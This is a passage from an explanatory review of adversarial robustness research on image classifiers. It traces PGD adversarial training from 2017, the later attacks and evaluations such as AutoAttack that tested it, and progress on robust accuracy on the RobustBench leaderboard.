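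This was better support than most earlier defences had. However, the challenge results at that point came from black-box attacks, and the group's own white-box attacks had already reduced accuracy further on both datasets. The entries were evidence that transferred attacks were hard to improve, but they provided little evidence of how the models would perform against an attacker who had the weights.

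### Who shared the hope

Mądry repeated the claim most often. In *Machine Learning*, slides for a 2018 MIT course, he blamed the failure of earlier defences on reliance on obscurity, the lack of a precise threat model and too little testing. After presenting the min-max problem, he wrote that "now, it is 'just' about the optimization"; the quotation marks around "just" are his.

The same slides also include his reservations. To explain how anyone could know that the method had worked, he listed tests with several strong attacks, the public challenge, inspection of the trained model and partial verification, but added, "We don't have a proof and verification is hard (for now)". He advised caution "but not pessimism", and ended by saying that this would take a lot of work "but we can get there".

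In December 2018 Mądry gave a tutorial at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, with Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who worked on provable defences. They asked "Are we doomed?" on a slide and answered that we aren't, but that the field needs to rethink how it does machine learning. Their rules for secure machine learning included not fully trusting a model's predictions, because of adversarial examples. Under the heading "Adversarial Robustness is Not Free", they listed more difficult training, larger models, a possible need for more data and a possible loss of ordinary accuracy.

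They also explained why they concentrated on small perturbations measured by a norm. They called the choice of which perturbations a model should withstand "an important question (that we put aside)", but wrote that the field would have to deal with small ones whatever the answer. This is a more modest case for norm-bounded robustness than the stepping-stone argument, because it treats robustness to small perturbations as necessary without promising that achieving it will lead to anything more.

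Packt Hub (2018), a technology news site, covered the tutorial for software developers. Its reporter passed on these warnings, writing that robustness "comes at a cost" and repeating the advice about not trusting predictions. The reporter was upbeat about the new techniques but didn't say the problem was nearly solved.

Mądry made the plainest statement of progress in a later talk, which cites papers from 2019. Next to the min-max objective he wrote, "We are (finally) starting to succeed here". The slides that follow return to the drawbacks, and much of the rest is about a different benefit. He argued that ordinary networks rely on patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and that robust training makes networks rely instead on features closer to the ones people use. By the end he defined adversarial robustness as a "framework for making our models better"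 and wrote that the "adversary" corresponds to a human critic. If the aim is better models in this sense, PGD training can succeed without making any system secure.

### DeepMind and AI safety

Researchers outside Mądry's circle were also hopeful, though not mainly about PGD training. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 28 March 2019) set out three lines of work: searching for a model's worst failures, training models to meet a stated specification, and proving that they meet it. The post is also known as *Towards Robust and Verified AI*, its title at its old address on the website of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

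They hoped to train models whose robustness could be proved. They noted that many models that seemed robust had "essentially 0%" accuracy under stronger attacks, and they proposed interval bound propagation as an alternative.

1. Write down the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take within the attacker's budget.
2. Compute from these the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer can take.
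3. Repeat this layer by layer until there is a range for every class score.
4. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the answer.

The computation is fast enough to run during training, so the network can learn weights that make the ranges narrow. The ranges are often wider than necessary because the method treats units as if they varied independently. For example, if two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, the difference between them is always 0, but the method computes a range of −1 to 1. A network can therefore be robust even when the method cannot prove it. Kohli and colleagues reported that this kind of training had lowered the provable error rate, an upper limit on the error any allowed attacker could cause, below the previous best on both MNIST and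 CIFAR-10. They still concluded that "much more work is needed".

They treated small image perturbations as a testbed for a broader problem. They applied the same kind of worst-case search to software agents that learn by trial and error, and found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to uncover. Some agents were as good as humans, on average, at finding a goal in a maze, but failed completely on surprisingly simple mazes.

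The idea reached people worried about accidents with advanced AI through 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact, which interviewed Kohli and presented his work as part of DeepMind's AI safety research. According to the introduction, the work matters because single mistakes by future autonomous systems could have very large consequences, so even a small probability of failure may be unacceptable. Adversarial search is attractive because it can find rare failures before deployment. That hope doesn't depend on whether PGD training makes image classifiers secure, although a clear success there would have strengthened it.

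### Doubts at the time

In June 2017, the same month as the MIT paper, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that they hoped for better defences "in the near future", but pointed out that better defences would make testing less informative. Models in 2017 were so easy to break that a simple test could expose the flaw. Once a defence survives the known tests, only a proof can show whether it works, and they expected any guarantee to "almost certainly be grounded in formal verification". PGD training soon became the first prominent case of this problem.

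Some of the doubts came from Mądry's own collaborators. In 2018, Schmidt, Santurkar and others, including Mądry, proved that robustness can require much more data than ordinary accuracy. In the problem they constructed, a single training example is enough for a classifier to be right more than 99% of the time, but doing better than chance under attack requires a number of examples that grows with the number of input values. The distribution was artificial, but the result was consistent with the gap between training and test results on CIFAR-10. Tsipras, Santurkar and others, again with Mądry, proved that for some distributions a robust classifier must be less accurate on ordinary inputs.

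The choice of threat model also drew criticism. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that real attackers are seldom limited to changes this small. Mądry wrote in his 2018 slides that there was "no good understanding yet" of how far anyone could resist adversarial examples.

### How common was the strong belief?

The belief that PGD training would solve adversarial examples is hard to find in print. The closest statement is the sentence about secure networks, which one group kept through three versions of one paper, along with a conclusion hedged with "hope" and "may". The 2018 course, the NeurIPS tutorial and the 2019 talk all involve Mądry, so they show one researcher's view over time rather than three further endorsements. DeepMind's researchers are the clearest independent case, and they put their hopes in provable training and verification.

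A weaker belief was more widespread. Mądry, Kolter and the DeepMind group all thought that the field had moved from fixing individual weaknesses to stating a goal precisely and making measurable progress towards it, though they all expected much more work. The record is thin, since it consists mainly of papers, slides and posts by people who were building defences, and some of them may have been more confident in private. But the people who developed PGD training were also among the first to publish its drawbacks, so it is unfair to say they simply promised that the problem would soon go away.

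### Five testable claims

The public statements of 2017–2019 contain five claims specific enough to compare with later evidence.

1. PGD-trained models will withstand other attacks within the same budget. This is the practical content of the first-order conjecture. An attack that stays within 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or 0.3 on MNIST, and does far more damage than PGD would count against it.
2. CIFAR-10 will become robustly classifiable. Mądry and colleagues gave no threshold, but they called a network with 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST "very robust". A CIFAR-10 network with similar accuracy at 8/255 would be a fair reading of what they expected.
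3. Larger networks and stronger training attacks will get there. This is a claim about the cause of progress, so it could fail even if robust accuracy rises, for instance if most of the gain comes from extra training data.
4. Robustness to small norm-bounded changes is a step towards full resistance. If that is right, the protection should carry over at least partly to larger changes and other kinds of attack, or the method should extend to them without much loss.
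5. Secure networks are near. This is the vaguest of the five because it has no deadline and "secure" has both a narrow meaning, resistance within the stated budget, and the ordinary one. Under either meaning, the claim becomes less plausible with each year that passes without such a network.

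## Did PGD-trained models withstand stronger attacks?

Eight months after the MIT paper, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the defences in the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The two that held up both used adversarial training, and one was the MIT group's.

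| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2, normalised) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 9% |
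| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (L2, normalised) | 55% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L∞) | 15% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the datasets and budgets differ. Defense-GAN, for example, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of simple digits, and the attackers argued that a flawless version of it would have kept 0%. A budget of 0.031 is almost exactly 8/255.

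### How the attackers got past the other defences

The seven defences disabled the gradient in different ways, and Athalye and colleagues found a way around each. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker gets no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. The developers had reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% for the encoding combined with adversarial training. The new attack cut these figures to 0% and 30%. The combination did worse than PGD training without the encoding because the developers had trained the network against a weaker attack.

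Other defences made the network's answer partly random. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, and its developers called a thorough attack over all the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over only a sample of those choices and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. PixelDefend used a generative model to move each image to a more probable one nearby, a computation so long that its gradient vanishes. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. An attack using an approximate gradient cut this to 9%, and adding PixelDefend to a PGD-trained network did not make it more robust.

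The attackers had some success against PGD training on individual images, but they wrote that their experiments "do not invalidate the claims in the paper". The 47% accuracy they reported is almost the same as the 47.04% that the MIT group's released network kept under the group's own 20-step attack, so the study confirmed the group's figure. Cascade adversarial training, which reuses adversarial examples made on an earlier model, also lived up to its claims, but those were weak. Its accuracy under attack was 15%, compared with more than 70% for PGD training at the same perturbation budget, which was smaller than the one behind the 47% figure.

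In their assessment of PGD training, Athalye and colleagues cautioned that earlier work had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet and that training only on L∞ examples gave limited protection against changes measured in other norms.

### Five signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues also listed five kinds of behaviour that suggest a defence is masking its gradients:

1. A one-step attack does more damage than a multi-step attack, which has probably got stuck.
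2. Transferred examples do more damage than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. It should always succeed, since it could replace the image altogether.
4. Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
5. A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success rate.

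Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, since examples transferred from an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under its developers' white-box attack. On the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network, 20-step PGD did more damage than FGSM or any transferred attack, as it should. Athalye and colleagues noted that the MIT group had run all the relevant tests before publication.

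A defence that shows none of the five signs may still be masking its gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but others came to use it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), which studied defences that inject random noise into the network. These defences often appear robust because they obfuscate gradients, and the signs don't catch every instance. The better evidence for PGD training therefore comes from years of attempts to break it.

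### The public challenges

The MIT group recorded attacks on its networks on two public pages, *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The group ended the black-box phase when it released the weights, for MNIST in October 2017 and for CIFAR-10 in December, and opened leaderboards for white-box attacks.

| Attack on the released network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
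|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack in the June 2017 paper, on the networks tested there | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Group's own best entry when the leaderboard opened | 89.62% (November 2017) | 47.04% (December 2017) |
| Best entry by the end of August 2018 | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| MultiTargeted (August 2019 on MNIST) | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| PGD with output-diversified starts (early 2020) | 88.13% | 44.00% |

An entry called Guided Local Attack set the last record on the MNIST board, 88.00%, on 30 August 2021. The group stopped accepting entries in May 2022. The MNIST network's accuracy fell by 1.62 points, or 162 of the 10,000 test images, between the opening entry and the last record. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy had fallen by 3.04 points by early 2020.

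Much of this loss came from running PGD for longer. On MNIST, a single run of 100 steps left accuracy at 92.52%. The 50 restarts behind the group's opening figure lowered it by 2.9 points, more than all the later attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, ten restarts of the same 20-step attack lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 45.21%, more than half of the eventual loss. Extra steps soon make little difference. A table in *ME-Net* (2019) shows a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network falling from 47.2% under seven steps to 45.2% under 40 and 45.0% under 1,000.

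The newer attacks mostly achieved the same results with less computation. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, which aims separate PGD runs at different wrong classes. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) starts PGD from points that give varied network outputs instead of from random pixels. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.00% with 20 runs of 150 steps, while a carefully tuned version of ordinary PGD used 180 runs of 1,000 steps to reach 44.51%. On MNIST, tuned PGD with 1,800 restarts lowered accuracy to 88.21%, within a quarter of a point of the lowest figure anyone submitted.

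Attackers had these networks' exact weights and training code and several years to break them, and they could earn a place on a public leaderboard. No earlier defence described here had withstood attacks under comparable conditions.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Training on PGD examples doesn't guarantee this kind of durability. In 2018 Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing for ImageNet. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the method adds a term to the adversarial training loss that pushes the network to give similar scores ("logits") to an image and its adversarial version. Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%.

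A few months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported that a longer PGD attack on the same defence, under the same threat model, reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The attack was targeted, so it had to produce one particular wrong label. That is harder than causing any error, which made the test comparatively easy for the defence.

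Engstrom and colleagues noted that logit pairing departs from the min-max problem in two ways. It mixes clean images into the training loss, and it trains on targeted examples, which may be far from the worst allowed perturbation. They plotted the loss around individual images to see how the defence had changed it, and recommended such plots as an extra check on new defences.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) judged the same family of methods somewhat less harshly in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two faster variants that need no adversarial examples. One makes the scores of pairs of clean images similar, even when the images belong to different classes, and the other penalises large scores. Mosbach and colleagues found that both only made adversarial examples harder for gradient attacks to find. Adversarial logit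 pairing itself could give some robustness, especially when combined with ordinary adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed.

Mosbach and colleagues also concluded that the result of a PGD test depends heavily on settings such as the number and size of its steps. Kannan's network and the MIT group's had both passed the PGD tests in their own papers, but longer attacks lowered the MIT network's accuracy by about two points and Kannan's to almost zero.

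### AutoAttack

When an attack's success depends on its settings, researchers can overstate their defence's robustness by choosing those settings badly. To avoid this, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it.

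The first component, Auto-PGD, removes PGD's fixed step size. A step that is too large jumps over the maximum, and one that is too small never gets near it. Auto-PGD works as follows:

1. Start with a step of twice the budget. For ε = 8/255 this is 16/255, enough to cross the whole allowed range at once.
2. Stop to check progress at fixed points, which for a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
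3. Halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size stayed the same at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since.
4. After each halving, go back to the best point so far and continue from there.

Croce and Hein also changed the loss, because the cross-entropy loss depends on the scale of the network's scores. If the scores for three classes are 5, 4 and 1, and the first class is correct, softmax gives that class a probability of 72%. If every score is a hundred times larger, the network makes the same decision, but the probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient becomes zero. Defensive distillation had stopped attackers in the same way.

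Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio, takes the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 4 and 1, the ratio is (5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = 0.25, and it stays 0.25 if all the scores are multiplied by the same factor. The attacker tries to push the ratio below zero, where the model misclassifies the input. On one CIFAR-10 defence with 81.3% clean accuracy, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy only to 79.7% with cross-entropy but to 41.2% with the new loss.

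The other two components cover cases where even a better PGD would fail. FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the network err, and AutoAttack then checks whether that change fits the budget. Square Attack uses no gradients, so masking them has no effect on it. It tries random changes, keeps those that lower the network's margin, and stops after 5,000 attempts.

### What AutoAttack did to published defences

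Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for every model but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Dataset and budget (L∞) | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, the MIT network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
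| PGD training, the MIT network | MNIST, 0.3 | 89.62% | 88.50% |
| Adversarial training with extra data (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| PGD training (Engstrom and colleagues, 2019) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 33.38% | 27.6% |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Zhang and Xu (2020) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Mustafa and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.32% | 0.28% |
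| Pang and colleagues (2020) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues (2019) | MNIST, 0.3 | 64.25% | 0.00% |

These drops changed which defences looked best. Croce and Hein list 25 CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. The MIT network from 2017 ranked seventeenth on the developers' published figures but tenth under AutoAttack, because seven models with higher published robustness turned out to be less robust. The nine models that stayed ahead of the MIT network lost at most 4.6 points. Croce and Hein observed that the most robust defences were all variations on adversarial training or fine-tuned versions of it.

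Defences with a random component also did badly. ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image, kept 68.2% accuracy in its developers' own test with seven attack steps, against 47.2% for the PGD-trained network. With 1,000 steps, the figures were 52.8% and 45.0%. Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over the randomness and reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 26.3%.

The three attacks in the set that use gradients gave similar results on the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 44.75% with cross-entropy and 44.28% with the new loss, and FAB reduced it to 44.75%. Square Attack did much less damage. All four attacks together reduced accuracy to 44.04%, defeating only 24 more images than the best single attack. MultiTargeted and the output-diversified attack, which Croce and Hein did not use, had reduced it to 44.03% and 44.00%. Because so many different attacks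 gave nearly the same result, the network's true accuracy under attack is probably close to 44%.

The most robust MNIST model in the comparison came with a proof that its accuracy under attack was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images. No bound this tight exists for the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network because, as Croce and Hein found, provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training at perturbation budgets as large as the one used for that network.

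### Defences that need their own attack

AutoAttack has since become the usual test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank defended classifiers. Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimum. Fixed settings can't suit every new design, and a defence could happen to stop AutoAttack's four attacks but no others.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Mądry and a colleague circumvented thirteen defences recently published at leading conferences by studying each one and adapting their attacks to it. The developers of all thirteen had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. On most of the defences, accuracy fell to that of a baseline model, so the defence had added nothing. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". That was slightly too strong,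 since partly automated searches have since beaten AutoAttack on some defences. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, particularly when AutoAttack seems to have overestimated a model's robustness.

Plain PGD is still not a dependable test of robustness, even though better tests exist. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared three losses on a range of defended networks and found none reliable enough on its own. On one CIFAR-10 network, attacks using a single loss left between 46.6% and 47.6% accuracy, while switching from one loss to another during the run left 44.5%. In Durgule's 2026 experiments on small networks, similar loss curves went with quite different robust accuracies, which suggests that a PGD run that seems to have converged still needs checking.

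Defences are hard to test, and this counts in favour of PGD training. A new defence has to survive attacks that its developers may not have thought of, whereas attackers have had since 2017 to find a weakness in PGD training. Its design is also simple, with no unusual component to work around, and it does little to hide the gradient, so standard attacks work about as well on it as they can.

### Was the first-order conjecture right?

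Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better than PGD. The conjecture does not hold for all networks. A CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, a stronger attack than the PGD of 2017, but the same algorithm with a different loss fooled it on every image. Both attacks use only gradients. Cross-entropy is at least 0.69 wherever the network errs, so there were points with a much higher loss that PGD could not find.

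The clustered losses that persuaded the MIT group were also less informative than they seemed, because even a hundred thousand restarts can end at similar losses if they share a step rule that stops the loss from rising further. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on the MIT networks, using seven different step sizes. The loss levelled off too early every time, and Auto-PGD reached higher losses whatever the number of steps. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) likewise found that Carlini and Wagner's attack generally needed smaller perturbations than PGD to fool the released networks.

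The attack's loss function mattered more than its step size. Across 43 defended models, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy loss left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Automatic step sizes lowered this by 0.84 points, while keeping the fixed steps and switching to Carlini and Wagner's loss lowered it by 4.42 points. The average includes several defences that mask their gradients, and cross-entropy fails most badly against these.

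Mądry and colleagues also expected attackers without gradients to do worse than attackers with them. This holds for their CIFAR-10 network, where Square Attack left 53.1% accuracy and the gradient attacks left about 44%. On their MNIST network, Square Attack left 88.56%, two points less than either version of Auto-PGD did, although PGD caught up with many more restarts. The network's thresholding filters probably hide part of the gradient, which Square Attack does not need because it uses random search.

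For PGD-trained networks, however, the conjecture was nearly correct. Tuned PGD came within about half a percentage point of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 and a quarter of a point on MNIST. A practitioner who ran PGD once with the 2017 settings would have overestimated robustness by about three points on CIFAR-10 and more than four on MNIST. These errors are small compared with the 30 or 40 points that several rival defences lost.

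The difference probably comes from the training. Kurakin's one-step network lowered its loss by making the attack fail. It is harder to make PGD fail, so classifying the attacked images correctly becomes the easier way to lower the loss. This explanation came after the results, and the min-max formula doesn't rule out a network that learns to make PGD fail. Adversarial logit pairing shows that a small change to training can produce one.

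The prediction that PGD-trained models would withstand other attacks within the same budget has held up well. No published attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 0.3 on MNIST lowered accuracy far more than a thorough PGD attack did. The measured accuracies are still upper bounds, because agreement between attacks does not prove that no stronger attack exists. Although the CIFAR-10 network withstood other attacks about as well as PGD, it still misclassified 56% of images under perturbations of up to 8/255.

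## How much has robust accuracy improved since 2017?

The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies 75% of test images correctly when AutoAttack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The network that the MIT group released in 2017 scores 44% on the same test. The CIFAR-10 record is still almost 14 points below the 89% that the group's MNIST network achieved under attack.

### The record by year

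Most of the figures below come from two sources. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the RobustBench standings as of July 2026. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports its own record and the two before it, by Wang and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues. The current leader is MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues. The June 2022 figure is the best result known when organisers scored a forecasting contest, described below.

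| Year | Network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Test | ImageNet, 4/255 (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues, in the paper | 45.8% | 20-step PGD | |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues, released network | 44.04% | AutoAttack | |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues (CIFAR-10), Engstrom and colleagues (ImageNet) | 59.53% | AutoAttack | 27.6% |
| June 2022 | Best known result | 66.6% | Contest outcome | |
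| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70.69% | AutoAttack | |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | AutoAttack | |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | AutoAttack | |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues (MeanSparse) | 75.28% | AutoAttack | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 15.5 points between the 2017 and 2019 networks, then took another five years to rise by about as much again. On ImageNet it more than doubled in five years, but at half the perturbation budget used for CIFAR-10, so the two columns can't be compared directly.

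The leaderboard has four tracks, and MeanSparse networks lead all of them.

| Track | Networks listed | Average AutoAttack accuracy | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into a hundred classes instead of ten, and under attack the best network still misclassifies more than half of them. Robust accuracy is higher on CIFAR-10 partly because its classes are few and distinct.

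MeanSparse modifies a network that has already been through adversarial training. It sets internal signals close to their average value to exactly that average, which removes small disturbances. The leading CIFAR-10 network has the same architecture as the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues and almost the same clean accuracy, so it is probably a modified copy, and the modification adds 1.57 points of robust accuracy. Flattening small changes may also mask gradients, which can make a network appear more robust than it is. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, offers some protection against this error, but an attack designed for MeanSparse would better test whether the gain is real.

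Bunzel also noted that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so by July 2026 the top of the leaderboard had not changed for well over a year. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting, and the standings alone don't show which.

### Slower than forecasters expected

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best published result on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The others were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and Something Something v2 (video recognition). Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, and 60 to 70 people took part.

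| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

CIFAR-10 robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. The error was small compared with the one on MATH, and the result was in the tail of the forecasters' distribution, whereas the MATH and MMLU results fell outside the 90% range. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly.

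The contest was a limited measure of what forecasters expected, because the average payout was about $20 per participant for each question and the platform restricted how wide a distribution people could enter. Still, the contrast between progress on robustness and on other benchmarks grew in the following year. According to the follow-up post *AI forecasting two years in*, the best results in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, each up by about 19 points in twelve months. The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about four points over roughly the same period, and only then reached the level that forecasters had expected for 2022.

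### Why robustness needs more data

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in a simple artificial problem, robustness can take far more data than ordinary accuracy. The same need for data may explain why the 2017 network did so much worse on attacked test images than on attacked training images.

Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and each input has d values. Each input is

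x = y·θ + σ·z

where θ is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, z is random Gaussian noise, and σ sets the strength of the noise and grows in proportion to d^(1/4). At any single position the noise drowns out the pattern. Across all d positions the pattern adds up while the noise mostly cancels.

A natural way to learn θ is to multiply each of n training examples by its label and average the results. The learned weights w equal θ plus noise of size σ/√n at each position. To classify a new input, the learner multiplies each value by its weight and takes the sign of the sum. With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and σ = 4.5, one training example is enough for more than 99% accuracy without an attacker.

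As in any linear model, an attacker who may change each value by ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. After one example most of that sum is leftover noise, which hardly affects ordinary inputs but gives the attacker something to push on at every position. When noise dominates, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ/√n, while the pattern contributes 1 per position to the score. The classifier survives only if 0.8·ε·σ/√n is less than 1. Solving for n gives

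n > 0.64·ε²·σ², which grows in proportion to ε²·√d

With ε = 0.5 and the values above, a classifier trained on one example is right about 1% of the time under attack, and one trained on ten is right about 98% of the time. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as the image above. If the noise grows with d as before, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but robustness takes about seven times as many examples as for the smaller image.

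This calculation covers only one way of learning, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that the same growth with √d applies to every learning method, apart from a logarithmic factor. Photographs are not Gaussian, so the formula can't be used to calculate how many CIFAR-10 images would be enough. It does explain why 50,000 training images can be ample for ordinary training but too few for PGD training.

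### Overfitting and unlabelled images

Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 how much this shortage hurts in practice. In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely reduces test accuracy much, even when the network fits its training images perfectly. But in PGD training, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through and then declines, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting, and found that stopping at the peak did as well as almost all the refinements of PGD training proposed since 2017. Some of the apparent progress of those years had therefore come from comparing new methods with a version of PGD training that had run for too long.

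Adding training images improves robust accuracy more than stopping training early does, and the extra images don't need human labels. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues, and separately Uesato and colleagues, trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to guess labels for a large collection of unlabelled ones, and ran adversarial training on both. The guesses are good enough because classifying unattacked images is easier than resisting attacks, which the network needs more varied images to learn. Carmon and colleagues' network also had a different training objective from the 2017 network, so the 15.5-point gain between the two can't all be attributed to the extra images.

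### Synthetic images

Suitable unlabelled photographs are limited, but a generative model can produce any number of images. Gowal and colleagues used generated images for adversarial training in 2021, and others soon trained on as many as 50 million. Although the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, the classifier benefits from seeing many different plausible images, even if none of them contains a new kind of object.

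The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. Researchers measure quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is zero when they match. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that better diffusion models, a type of image generator, made adversarial training more effective, and they reached 70.69% robust accuracy.

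How far this could go was the subject of the 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They trained 238 networks with different amounts of everything that seemed to matter:

- Eight sizes of WideResNet, a standard family of image networks, from 6 million to 316 million weights.
- Between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, which the network saw once each, with rare exceptions.
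- Seven levels of image quality, with FID from 35.54 down to 1.65. Some of the variation came from running the same generator for fewer steps, which makes its images worse.

Training used the same attack throughout, with ten PGD steps of 2/255. The test used 40 steps of PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, which takes less compute than AutoAttack and tends to give robust accuracy about one point higher.

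### The scaling law

The aim was a formula that predicts the loss from the number of weights N, the number of training images D and the image quality. The simplest method fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each level of computation. It also showed how best to divide extra computation between a larger network and more images. The network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate when the images are good, but with the worst images most of the extra computation should go into a larger network, because more bad images help little.

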